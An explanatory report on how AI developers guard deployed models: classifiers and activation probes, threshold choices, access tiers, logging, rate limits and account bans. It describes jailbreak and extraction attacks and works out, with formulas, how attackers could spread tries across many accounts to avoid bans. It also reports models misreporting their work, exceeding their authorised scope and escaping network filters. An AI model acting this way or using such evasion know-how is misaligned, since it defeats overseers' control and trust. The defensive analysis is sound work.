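Further testing exposed a weakness in having one classifier for requests and another for replies. Attackers could make the request and the reply each look harmless, even though the two together were clearly harmful. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that these disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one disguise and to 49% under another. Because the loss varied so much, the researchers expected attackers to find disguises that weakened the model less.

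The developers replaced the request classifier with an "exchange classifier", which checks the reply in the context of the request, and dropped the separate check on replies. Red teamers had found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the old design. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if the attack got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Against the new design, they found two in 226,000 attempts, less than half the rate. This is weak evidence that the new design is less vulnerable, because with so few cases, a result at least this favourable to it would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally vulnerable. The new classifier cost 50% more to run than the two checks it replaced.

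### Screening traffic with the model's activations

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues put a lightweight test in front of the stronger classifier, as in the two-stage filter for training data. The first test can flag many harmless exchanges because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

The first version used a small language model to screen traffic and sent about 10% of it to the stronger classifier. Together with better engineering, this cut the computation needed for the exchange classifier by a factor of 5.4. Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for this version, but expert red teamers outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

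The researchers then replaced the small language model with a linear probe. The protected model produces activations anyway as it processes a conversation, and the probe turns them into a score with very little extra work:

probability of harm = *σ*(**w** · **a** + *b*).

Here **a** is the list of activations, **w** gives each one a weight, *b* is a constant, and *σ* converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The researchers estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 calculations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. Only someone with white-box access to the model, such as its developer, can build such a probe.

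The probe has to give a score at every token, but each training example had only one label for the whole exchange. A harmful conversation may begin with several harmless sentences, which the probe should not learn to flag. The researchers therefore gave the most weight in training to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would not trigger a block. Both changes reduced the number of successful attacks.

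In the finished system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of them to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model. The system then decides whether to block each of these exchanges based on a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier. Combining the probe and the classifier works well because they tend to make different mistakes. The outputs of two ordinary classifiers matched more often, so adding the second helped less.

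| | First generation (2025) | Next generation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What the system checks | Request and reply separately | Reply in the context of the request |
| Result against attacks | Blocked 95% of automated attacks | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals of real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% |

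The very large drop in computation is well supported, because a probe needs so little calculation. The gain in protection is less certain. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four at the old design's rate, but the difference could be partly luck. Red teamers also spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the new system without finding a universal jailbreak, but the two-stage version before it had also withstood its bounty programme before other experts broke it.

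Anthropic measured the 0.05% refusal rate by running the new system in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. Cunningham and colleagues reported a rate of 0.073% for their own version of the old design, so most of the improvement from 0.38% did not come from the probe.

### Where to set the threshold

A classifier produces a score, and the developer sets the threshold above which the system blocks a conversation. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service handles 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them are harmful.

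| | Looser threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful conversations blocked | 95% | 99% |
| Share of harmless conversations blocked | 0.5% | 3% |
| Harmful conversations that get through | 50 | 10 |
| Honest users stopped | About 50,000 | About 300,000 |

The stricter threshold stops 40 more harmful conversations, but it also stops about 250,000 more honest users, or more than 6,000 for each extra harmful conversation. Almost nobody would accept that trade-off to prevent offensive jokes, but a developer might accept it if each of the 40 conversations could help someone make a biological weapon.

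Even at the looser threshold, fewer than 2% of the blocked conversations are harmful, so a block on its own is poor evidence that a user is an attacker. The daily totals also don't show how likely one person is to succeed by trying repeatedly. Someone with a 5% chance of getting through on each attempt has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. At the stricter threshold, the chance over ten attempts falls to about 10%.

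Moving the threshold reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the developer needs a better classifier, which takes longer to build. A developer with a launch date may therefore start with a strict threshold and loosen it as the classifier improves.

### The safety margin around Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a "safety margin" (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It made this margin much larger for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than for any earlier model.

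Requests can be arranged along a line from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. If the developer blocked requests only from the point where harm begins, a jailbreak that shifted the boundary slightly would let harmful requests through. A margin moves the boundary towards the harmless end, so the same shift would let through only requests that were probably harmless anyway. A universal jailbreak would still get past the whole margin.

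Anthropic later published the categories it uses to draw this line. Its classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that security professionals do legitimately, such as testing whether they can break into a client's network. The margin covers much of a low-risk category, which includes finding software flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic intends to allow debugging and installing security updates, but the margin catches some of these requests too.

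Soon after the launch, researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report led to the model's temporary suspension. Anthropic judged the jailbreak minor because it found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws and every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it described its comparison in enough detail for others to check.

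Anthropic trained a new classifier within about two and a half weeks and reported that it blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. But it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only one technique, so it doesn't establish whether Anthropic had fixed the underlying weakness or only trained the classifier to recognise this example of it.

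Anthropic set an even wider margin for biology, launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and sent to a less capable model instead. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* argued that the filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model, giving the question "What is protein?" as an example.

Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules with advice from experts, describing harmless uses in more detail, and retraining the classifier on new examples. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the update reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 still did not answer requests about virology, toxicology or molecular design, so professional biologists could not yet use it for much of their work.

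Anthropic argued that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. Most of the burden of the broad block fell on biology students and people with ordinary health questions, while everyone else could use the model in the meantime. The 85% figure measures how much of that burden Anthropic removed, but not whether the narrower classifier is easier to get past. Anthropic reported only that the narrower classifier still generally caught harmful and high-risk requests.

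Developers also have to decide whether to tell users when a request is restricted. According to Understanding AI, Anthropic at first made Fable 5 give worse answers to people who asked for help training advanced language models, without telling them. After strong criticism, it switched to openly passing those requests to an older model. A hidden safeguard gives an attacker less to learn from, but an honest user can't tell whether a poor answer is a mistake or a restriction.

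### Taking away a tool or feature

When a failure depends on a tool, the developer can disconnect the tool without having to recognise the attack. A model with no access to an email account can't email anyone's files, whatever an attacker persuades it to attempt. The change is quick to make and easy to reverse, but it also stops every legitimate use of the tool, which may be what customers are paying for.

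OpenAI used this kind of fix on models still in training. It had paused training of its most advanced models after an agent got around the filters on its internet access and reached a public chatbot, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported in November that the company had recently resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. A complete disconnection doesn't depend on a filter correctly identifying each forbidden connection. The likely drawback is that models can no longer practise on live websites, although a developer can build imitations.

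Developers can also block the use of an ability that remains in the model. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra at launch to defensive security tasks, such as reviewing code, and blocked it from creating exploits. This gives less protection than disconnecting a tool, because the restriction depends on refusals and classifiers that recognise requests for exploits, and a successful jailbreak could restore the ability.

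### Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that, with the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that stronger protections made the release acceptable. Later the same month, it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved.

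OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

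NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also improved by becoming less likely to give up when a task got difficult, but that it tried to use outside tools when doing so could be unsafe. These changes may be connected, since a model trained to keep going has more chances to look for a way around an obstacle. This is a guess, but it illustrates how training that fixes one fault could make another worse.

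None of the quicker fixes suits this failure well. A classifier for dangerous subjects would not help, because the model could exceed its instructions while doing harmless office work. A monitor would have to know what the user had authorised and compare every action with it. Removing the model's tools would prevent most unauthorised actions, but OpenAI had designed the model to carry out long tasks with little help, which it can't do without tools. Removing them also would not make the model's reports more honest.

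OpenAI therefore planned to keep the underlying model and train it further with reinforcement learning, Asianet Newsable reported. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, about seven weeks after the news that it had shelved GPT-6.1. That was a long delay, given that Anthropic had released a competing model on the day of that news. But companies usually need far longer to develop a new model from scratch, and OpenAI could keep selling GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

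Bloomberg reported OpenAI's claims that the new version was better at professional work and followed directions more closely when making slides, documents and spreadsheets. A model that follows directions about a spreadsheet may still exceed its authority, and the report included no figures for the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1.

Holding back a release protects customers and anyone they might harm, but it does not protect people from a model the developer still runs. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. A company that keeps training a shelved model therefore still has to restrict the model's tools and monitor what it does.

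## Deciding who gets access and what they can see

A tester hired by a bank to break into its network asks for the same help as a thief, so a classifier can't tell them apart by reading the request. Anthropic explained that the difference lies in who is doing the work and under what authorisation. Changing the classifier's threshold doesn't help, because that information isn't in the conversation. Anthropic said Fable 5 would block both until the company could better limit access to people it knew to be legitimate.

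A developer can get some of that information by deciding who may use which version of a model and what users have to prove first. It also decides what the terms of use forbid, how long to keep records, and how much the interface reveals. Attackers have no say in these decisions as long as the developer hosts the model.

### One model under two names

In June 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5, but its classifiers look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for apparent attempts at distillation. When they detect one, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Only approved partners received Mythos 5, which did not have the cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic also planned a separate programme for biologists that would lift the biology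 and chemistry safeguards but keep the cybersecurity ones.

In early data, Opus 4.8 stepped in during fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions. The burden is uneven, since a virologist would see the notice constantly and a novelist might never see it. The public version loses little outside the restricted fields. Anthropic kept the same arrangement for the 5.2 versions in November, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a set of scientific research tasks.

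With this design, Anthropic doesn't have to train a weaker model for the public, but the design depends heavily on the classifiers because anyone who gets past all of them can use the abilities of Mythos 5. An outside bug bounty ran for more than 1,000 hours before the launch without producing a universal jailbreak, although AISI had made progress towards one in a brief first round of testing.

### Three tiers for security work

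According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company began in April by giving an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, to chosen partners. These were 11 outside organisations, including Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It later added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. In August, SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic was still expanding Mythos access mainly to organisations that protected critical infrastructure and met strict security requirements. Other vetted teams could get reduced safeguards only on the Opus and Sonnet models.

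In October, Anthropic merged these arrangements into one programme with three tiers, announced in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The table draws on news reports about the programme from Help Net Security (*Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, 2026) and Punto Informatico (*Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti*).

| Tier | Who may apply | What they must show or set up | What the tier permits |
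|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Teams protecting systems they own or maintain, smaller security firms, open-source maintainers, individuals with a record of reporting flaws | Identity; review takes a few days | Investigating incidents, analysing malware, finding and confirming flaws |
| Red Team Access | Company and government red teams, security testing firms; no individuals | Company checks, login that resists phishing, controlled credentials; review may take a few weeks | The same, plus authorised break-in tests and simulated attacks |
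| Specialized Access | A limited group authorised to test systems such as power grids, flight software and interbank transfers | Case-by-case review with the US government | The fewest blocks of any tier |

Anthropic states that its terms of use apply in full at every tier. Red Team customers may test only systems they have permission to assess, and classifiers still block them from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems.

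Anthropic measured the difference between tiers by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten challenges that involve planning and carrying out a multi-stage attack, with five attempts at each. Under the public safeguards, the classifiers blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, the classifiers stopped 46 attempts at some point, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model succeeded in 34.

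Defense Access is therefore much closer to the public version than to Red Team Access when someone attempts a whole attack. But with four successes out of 50, a dishonest customer in the lowest tier would still gain something the public can't get by asking directly.

### OpenAI's separate security model

OpenAI keeps its strongest security abilities in a separate model. Security professionals who need more than the public GPT-6 Astra allows can apply to Daybreak, a programme with one tier for defenders (Daybreak Blue) and another for authorised offensive work (Daybreak Red).

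In November 2026, OpenAI released a model for the second group. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within the limits that researchers set. Only selected Daybreak Red customers got it at first. The other Daybreak Red customers were due to get it over the following weeks and could use the older GPT-5.6 Cyber until then, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*.

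If a developer keeps its best security model separate, jailbreaking its other models gives an attacker less. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most security tasks, even when Astra doesn't refuse. Someone who jailbreaks Astra would still lack OpenAI's best security model, whereas a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 would unlock Anthropic's. The advantage is limited, though, because OpenAI rates Astra as "Critical" for cyberattacks. The company also has to train, test and guard a second model.

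Checking the user doesn't ensure that an AI agent will attack only what the user is allowed to test. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, with no malicious customer involved. Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?* reports that GPT-6 Cyber stayed within bounds 99.93% of the time in a test designed to lead it outside them, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer model therefore went out of bounds about once in 1,400 times, rather than once in 18. OpenAI ran the test itself and had trained the newer model on a simulation of the Hugging Face incident, so the model could go out of bounds more often on unfamiliar work.

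### Checking identity and protecting accounts

Suppose, with invented figures, that 2,000 organisations apply for permission to do offensive security work, and 100 of them are fronts for criminals. The developer's checks reject 95% of the fronts and 10% of the honest applicants, so it admits five fronts and 1,710 honest organisations, and turns away 190 honest ones. The checks reduce the share of fronts from one in 20 applicants to about one in 340 of those admitted, which justifies blocking far fewer requests from this group.

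Each criminal who gets access gains more than an ordinary jailbreaker would, because the classifiers no longer block most tasks. Stolen accounts may also be a bigger problem than false applications. If criminals steal the logins of 1% of the honest customers in a year, they gain about 17 accounts, more than three times as many as they got through false applications.

According to *GPT-6-Cyber*, a page in the software directory TrustList, OpenAI requires organisations in Daybreak Red, one of its higher access tiers, to use single sign-on, where staff log in through their employer's own system, and to require a second proof of identity besides a password. Single sign-on lets an employer cut off access when someone leaves. Business Today reports that OpenAI also limits high-risk tools to approved network addresses, which makes a stolen login harder to use from elsewhere.

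Identity checks work better for some facts than others. A developer can confirm that a testing firm exists and employs the applicant, but it can't easily confirm that the firm's client agreed to a particular test. Some facts about users also can't be checked quickly. When the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to keep foreign nationals off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

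The terms of use partly make up for what the checks can't establish. A rule against testing other people's systems stops nobody by itself, but a vetted firm that breaks it can lose its access and perhaps its reputation. An anonymous user has less to lose and may open another account.

### Keeping records

To enforce its terms, a developer needs to know what its customers did. Anthropic keeps business traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic through other companies' cloud services. It says that it doesn't train models on these records, that it logs each time a person looks at them, and that it deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

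Developers keep records of exchanges to catch attacks that no single request reveals. An attacker could divide a project into 20 harmless questions and ask one a day. A classifier that checks one exchange at a time would probably miss the pattern, but a monitor with access to the whole month's exchanges might find it. If the attacker spread the questions over three months, usually only the last month's would still be on record.

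Retention is a problem for customers that handle confidential material and have negotiated contracts under which Anthropic stores nothing. For these customers, Anthropic plans to offer Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system that runs automated monitoring on records kept in the customer's own infrastructure. Until it is available, eligible members of the verification programme that already have such contracts can keep them for Mythos 5.2. This means that some of the customers with the fewest blocks also leave the least evidence, so Anthropic has to rely on its initial checks and real-time classifiers.

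According to The Vanguard USA, OpenAI now has GPT-6 Cyber check in with the company more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Daybreak customers can refuse to let OpenAI train on their data.

### The cost of being shut out

Anthropic acknowledges that the safeguards on its public models block most security work. It listed reverse-engineering malware and responding to incidents as harmless uses of Fable 5, but the October programme offers very similar work as a benefit of Defense Access. The safety margin on the public model therefore presumably blocks much of this work.

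Independent researchers can't apply for Red Team Access, although many of them earn their living from bug bounties, which often involve showing that a flaw is exploitable. Anthropic gives eligible organisations Defense Access while they wait for a decision on the higher tier, so they lack only the offensive features until then.

Some researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put defenders at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weights models with the safeguards removed, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by The Vanguard USA. Defenders can download the same models, but running a large one is expensive, and they lose the head start that a better hosted model would give them.

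Results from organisations with access give some idea of that loss. Project Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, though Punto Informatico notes that only 33 organisations supplied figures. Anthropic found about 5,500 more in open-source software. Organisations that weren't admitted presumably have many similar flaws that nobody has found.

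Punto Informatico also reports only about 9,300 patches so far. One patch can fix several flaws, so the number of patches isn't directly comparable to the number of flaws found, but the gap suggests that even well-staffed organisations find flaws much faster than they repair them. Admitting more people would uncover more flaws, but more people would also know about the unrepaired ones.

Developers can give outsiders some of a model's benefits without giving them the model itself. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes how the company offers Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests patches. Business customers can use the newer Mythos 5.2 there without joining the verification programme. An attacker can do less with a fixed-purpose scanner than in an open conversation, but might still submit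 stolen code or an open-source program that other people use.

An easier alternative is to let users retry a blocked request on a less capable model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose safeguards stopped roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. A programmer who only wants to fix a bug may find the weaker model's answer good enough, but a researcher working on a hard problem probably won't.

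More precise classifiers further reduce the burden on legitimate users. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Blocks fell by about 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology. The company says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. The percentages don't show how many of the remaining blocks are mistakes.

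### What the interface reveals

Some APIs once gave customers much more information than the text of the reply. A language model's last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token it might write next. When an API returns those scores, or probabilities calculated from them, it reveals something about the layer that produced them.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the entire last layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only ordinary API access. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI was still selling. A model's width is the number of internal values that its last layer receives. They estimated that recovering GPT-3.5 Turbo's last layer would cost less than $2,000. The last layer is a small part of a model and not enough to run a copy, but companies had treated even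 the width as a secret.

The researchers warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. OpenAI had let customers adjust the odds of particular tokens and see the resulting probabilities. It stopped returning the adjusted probabilities. This removed a cheap source of information for attackers, but honest customers could no longer use the two features together either.

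Probabilities can also help a jailbreaker by showing which failed attempts came close to working, as they did for GPT-Red in training. Being able to edit an earlier message helps too, since the attacker can undo a blocked step and keep the progress made before it. Anthropic made the same assumption when it tested Fable 5, and let its automated attacker restart or rewind the conversation after each block.

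Telling users which safeguard blocked them has helped attackers in tests. A developer can still tell users about the block, as Anthropic does when it says that Opus 4.8 has replied, without revealing which classifier acted, what score it gave, or which words raised the score.

### How far secrecy helps

Keeping a classifier's rules secret mainly slows attackers down. They have to discover the rules by trial and error, and each attempt adds to a record that may lead the company to suspend the account.

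Anthropic publishes the categories that Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block. It also publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions that the model reads before a conversation, and doesn't treat a trick that reveals them as a security risk. Attackers therefore know what the classifiers are supposed to block, but they can't test against them in private because they don't have the classifiers themselves.

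Keeping details of the main model secret is less useful when attacks transfer between models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' trained attacker usually succeeded even against chat models it had not been trained against. Secrecy probably protects a classifier better, since attackers can download many chat models to practise on but not the company's classifier. They could try to build a substitute, because Anthropic has published how it trains its own classifiers.

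A developer can find out how much its safeguards depend on secrecy by testing them against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Suppose ordinary attacks succeed 1% of the time and adaptive ones 40%. The safeguards would then be much weaker if an employee leaked their design or an attacker worked it out. If the rates were 1% and 2%, the developer could publish the design at little risk.

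Secrecy also makes a company's claims harder to check. For example, outsiders can't easily confirm that Fable 5.2's safeguards block 55% less while remaining as robust as before. Anthropic does give some outsiders access. AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards on Fable 5. Anyone can report a Fable 5 jailbreak through a public scheme. These reports can prove that a failure exists, but only invited testers have the kind of access needed to measure how often failures occur.

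The details most worth hiding are those that help attackers improve their next attempt, such as classifier scores. Publishing how many harmless requests a system blocks, or how long invited testers took to get past it, helps attackers much less and lets outsiders judge how well the system works.

### What remains after the weights are public

All these controls end once the developer publishes the weights, because users then run the model on their own machines without an account.

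| What the developer had | After it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Access tiers, identity checks and records | Gone |
| Classifiers around the model | Users can leave them out |
| Limits on what the interface shows | Gone; every user has white-box access |
| Refusal training and other fixes made before release | Still in the weights, until someone trains them away |
| Filtered training data | Still effective, and harder to undo than the other safeguards |
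| Private knowledge of the training data | Kept, if the developer doesn't publish the data |
| Later repairs | Only for users who choose to install a new version |

The developer's earlier work therefore matters more. Filtering helps most here, but fixes to ordinary faults also last, because honest users have no reason to remove them. Someone who downloads a model to summarise documents benefits from any training against prompt injection, even though an attacker could undo that training on another copy.

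Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't delete the copies that people have downloaded, passed on or altered. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to discover the misuse and identify the person responsible. Releasing a corrected version doesn't help against attackers either, because they will keep the faulty one. Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 for every user at once only because the weights had stayed on machines it controlled.

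Because attacks can transfer between models, a company that publishes a small model can weaken the protection of a larger, similarly trained model that it sells access to. Before publishing the small model, the company can test how well attacks on it work against the larger one.

Public weights also have benefits, which are as permanent as the risks. Researchers can examine the model without the company's permission, as Xiao and Aranguri did with OLMo 2, and defenders who haven't been admitted to any access programme can use it without blocks.

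Open weights also limit how long access tiers for hosted models are useful, because attackers can get a restricted ability once somebody publishes a model that has it. When Anthropic started Project Glasswing, it said it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate". On that view, restricted access gives defenders time to repair their software before attackers have equally good tools, and its value depends on how many repairs they finish in that time.

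## Setting rate limits and banning accounts

While a developer hosts a model, every request passes through computers the developer controls or rents, so it can count requests, slow them down and close the accounts that send them. These measures can make an attack slower and more expensive, but they rarely make it impossible. Their effect depends on how many requests the attack needs and how easily the attacker can get another account.

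### What a limit can cap

The simplest rate limit counts only requests. Someone could get around it by packing many questions into one long request, so developers can cap tokens too. They can also limit the number of accounts per payment card or phone number, to discourage people from opening ten accounts to get ten times as many requests.

A limit that only protects a company's computers from overload may be far too high to hinder an attacker. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) mentions that Google's image-recognition service then allowed each user 1,800 queries a minute. One attack the researchers tested on their own image classifier needed about 14,700 queries to make it mislabel a picture, which would take about eight minutes at that rate.

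A much lower limit disrupts service for honest customers, because an online shop's chatbot may send more requests in an hour than an attacker needs in a month. A developer can give established businesses a higher limit than new personal accounts, but this makes business accounts more attractive to attackers.

### Which attacks need many requests

| Attack | Requests to the model | What a tight limit does |
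|---|---|---|
| Searching for a new jailbreak | Often thousands of failed tries | Slows the search |
| Data extraction | Very many, because few replies contain private text | Slows the collection |
| Distillation | From about 1,000 to many millions | Slows large campaigns, but hardly affects small ones |
| Using a jailbreak that already works | A few for each question | Very little |
| Poisoning | None | Nothing |

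Perez and colleagues asked their chatbot 100,000 questions to look for leaked phone numbers. A customer limited to 200 requests a day would need 500 days to ask as many. Distillation can take as few as 1,000 examples, which a customer limited to 100 requests a day could collect in ten days.

Rate limits do little to stop an attacker who already has a reliable jailbreak. If the jailbreak works half the time, a cap of 100 requests a day still allows about 50 answers a day. The attacker may not have needed many requests to find it either, because a jailbreak developed on a model with public weights, where no rate limit applies, can transfer to the restricted model.

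Bans can still help at that point if the attacker's project is long. OpenAI expects that someone trying to make a biological weapon would have to keep coming back for help with problems at different steps. Frequent refusals or bans would slow that person down even if some requests got through.

### How long a search takes

The formula for a red team's chance of finding a rare failure also gives an attacker's chance of at least one success in *n* independent tries, where *p* is the chance that each one succeeds:

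1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one try in 2,000 gets past the safeguards and each account is limited to 100 tries a day. An attacker needs 2,000 tries on average, which takes 20 days with one account.

| Days with one account | Tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5% |
| 20 | 2,000 | 63% |
| 60 | 6,000 | 95% |

With 1,000 accounts, the attacker can make 100,000 tries a day, so 2,000 tries take about half an hour. Each account sends only two requests in that time, far below its limit. A limit on each account therefore gives little protection unless the developer also makes it hard for one person to open many accounts.

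Real tries are rarely independent. Attackers learn from their failures, so *p* may rise over time, and it may drop to zero if the developer fixes the weakness before they succeed. Tries can also fail for a shared reason. Suppose one attacker in ten has an approach that works once in 200 tries, and the other nine have approaches that never work. The average success rate is still one in 2,000, but after 2,000 tries each, only about 10% of the attackers have succeeded, compared with 63% if every try had an independent one-in-2,000 chance.

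### What bans add to the cost

Suppose the developer's classifiers flag 90% of the tries, and the developer closes an account at its tenth flag. Each account then lasts about 11 tries, so an attacker who makes 2,000 tries uses up about 180 accounts, which cost $3,600 at $20 each. Without bans, a patient attacker could have made all 2,000 tries from one account.

The average cost of a search is roughly

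cost = *fc* / (*pb*),

where *f* is the share of tries that the classifiers flag, *c* is the price of an account, *p* is the chance that a try succeeds, and *b* is the number of flags that leads to a ban. If a better classifier halves *p*, the cost doubles. Halving *b* has the same effect. A developer that closed accounts at the first flag would raise the cost to $36,000, but it would also ban many more honest users.

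Some attackers will pay much less than the average. About one in 20 would succeed within the first 100 tries, after losing nine accounts worth $180 in total. If many people are searching, one of them will probably succeed that early and can then share the jailbreak with the rest.

An attacker can also avoid bans by making fewer tries on each account. With 250 accounts and eight tries on each, no account could reach ten flags, so a developer that counts flags separately for each account would never close one. This costs $5,000, somewhat more than before.

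The UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* describes an automated attack that beat strong Anthropic and OpenAI classifiers in 2026. The attack took 660,000 queries against Anthropic, costing about $330, and 800,000 against OpenAI, costing about $210. The accounts used were exempt from bans, and the queries drew so many flags that an ordinary user would probably have lost their account. If the classifiers flagged half of the 660,000 queries (another invented figure) and the developer banned an account at every tenth flag, an attacker would go through 33,000 accounts, which would cost $660,000 at $20 each.

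### Comparing requests with each other

The institute recommended that developers look for suspicious patterns across many requests, because better classifiers alone might not stop such an attack. Researchers call this stateful detection because the system keeps a record, or "state", of earlier requests.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner developed an early system for detecting attacks on image classifiers. Someone trying to make a classifier mislabel a picture may send it thousands of slightly different copies, which look suspicious as a series even if no single copy does. The system stored compressed descriptions of each account's recent pictures and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar ones on record. If the new picture was too close to them on average, the system flagged an attack, and the developer could close the account.

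The researchers measured the defence by how many accounts an attacker would lose. Standard attacks eventually succeeded, but the system detected them more than 200 times on average for each mislabelled picture. The most effective attack they could design with knowledge of the defence succeeded 76% of the time, and an attacker using it would lose 97 accounts.

An attacker with only one account could avoid detection by waiting for old queries to drop out of the record. If the developer kept queries for 100 hours, avoiding all 97 detections this way would take over a year. This record would have cost at most 14 cents per user per month at 2019 prices. Chen, Carlini and Wagner also suggested closing accounts after a random delay, because closing an account immediately shows the attacker which query gave the attack away. The delay hides this but lets the attacker make a few extra queries.

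*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reports adaptive attacks that worked well against the 2019 defence and three other systems. Researchers are still improving the idea. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a newer image defence and found that the 2023 attack method succeeded only by distorting pictures so much that the attack lost its purpose. However, the newer defence's own designers ran those tests, and the 2019 defence had also looked strong in its designers' tests.

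A developer can't solve the problem just by tuning the detector. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) derives upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these systems can detect, and analyses how detection trades off against false positives.

Similarity is less helpful for language models, because an attacker can split a harmful project into questions that don't resemble each other. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers defences that store a user's past requests and replies and judge whether together they point to misuse. To test these defences, the researchers wanted questions that weak models can't answer, safe strong models refuse to answer, and strong models without refusals do answer. An attacker who succeeds on such questions got help that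 a weaker model couldn't have provided.

OpenAI similarly monitors accounts that use GPT-5.6. When an account reaches a set level of risk in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, OpenAI may send it for a deeper automated review, and sometimes a human review. The company may also act against research that has legitimate uses if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of requests moving towards harm. It may monitor the account more closely, block requests more strictly, suspend or ban the account, or invite the user to apply for trusted access.

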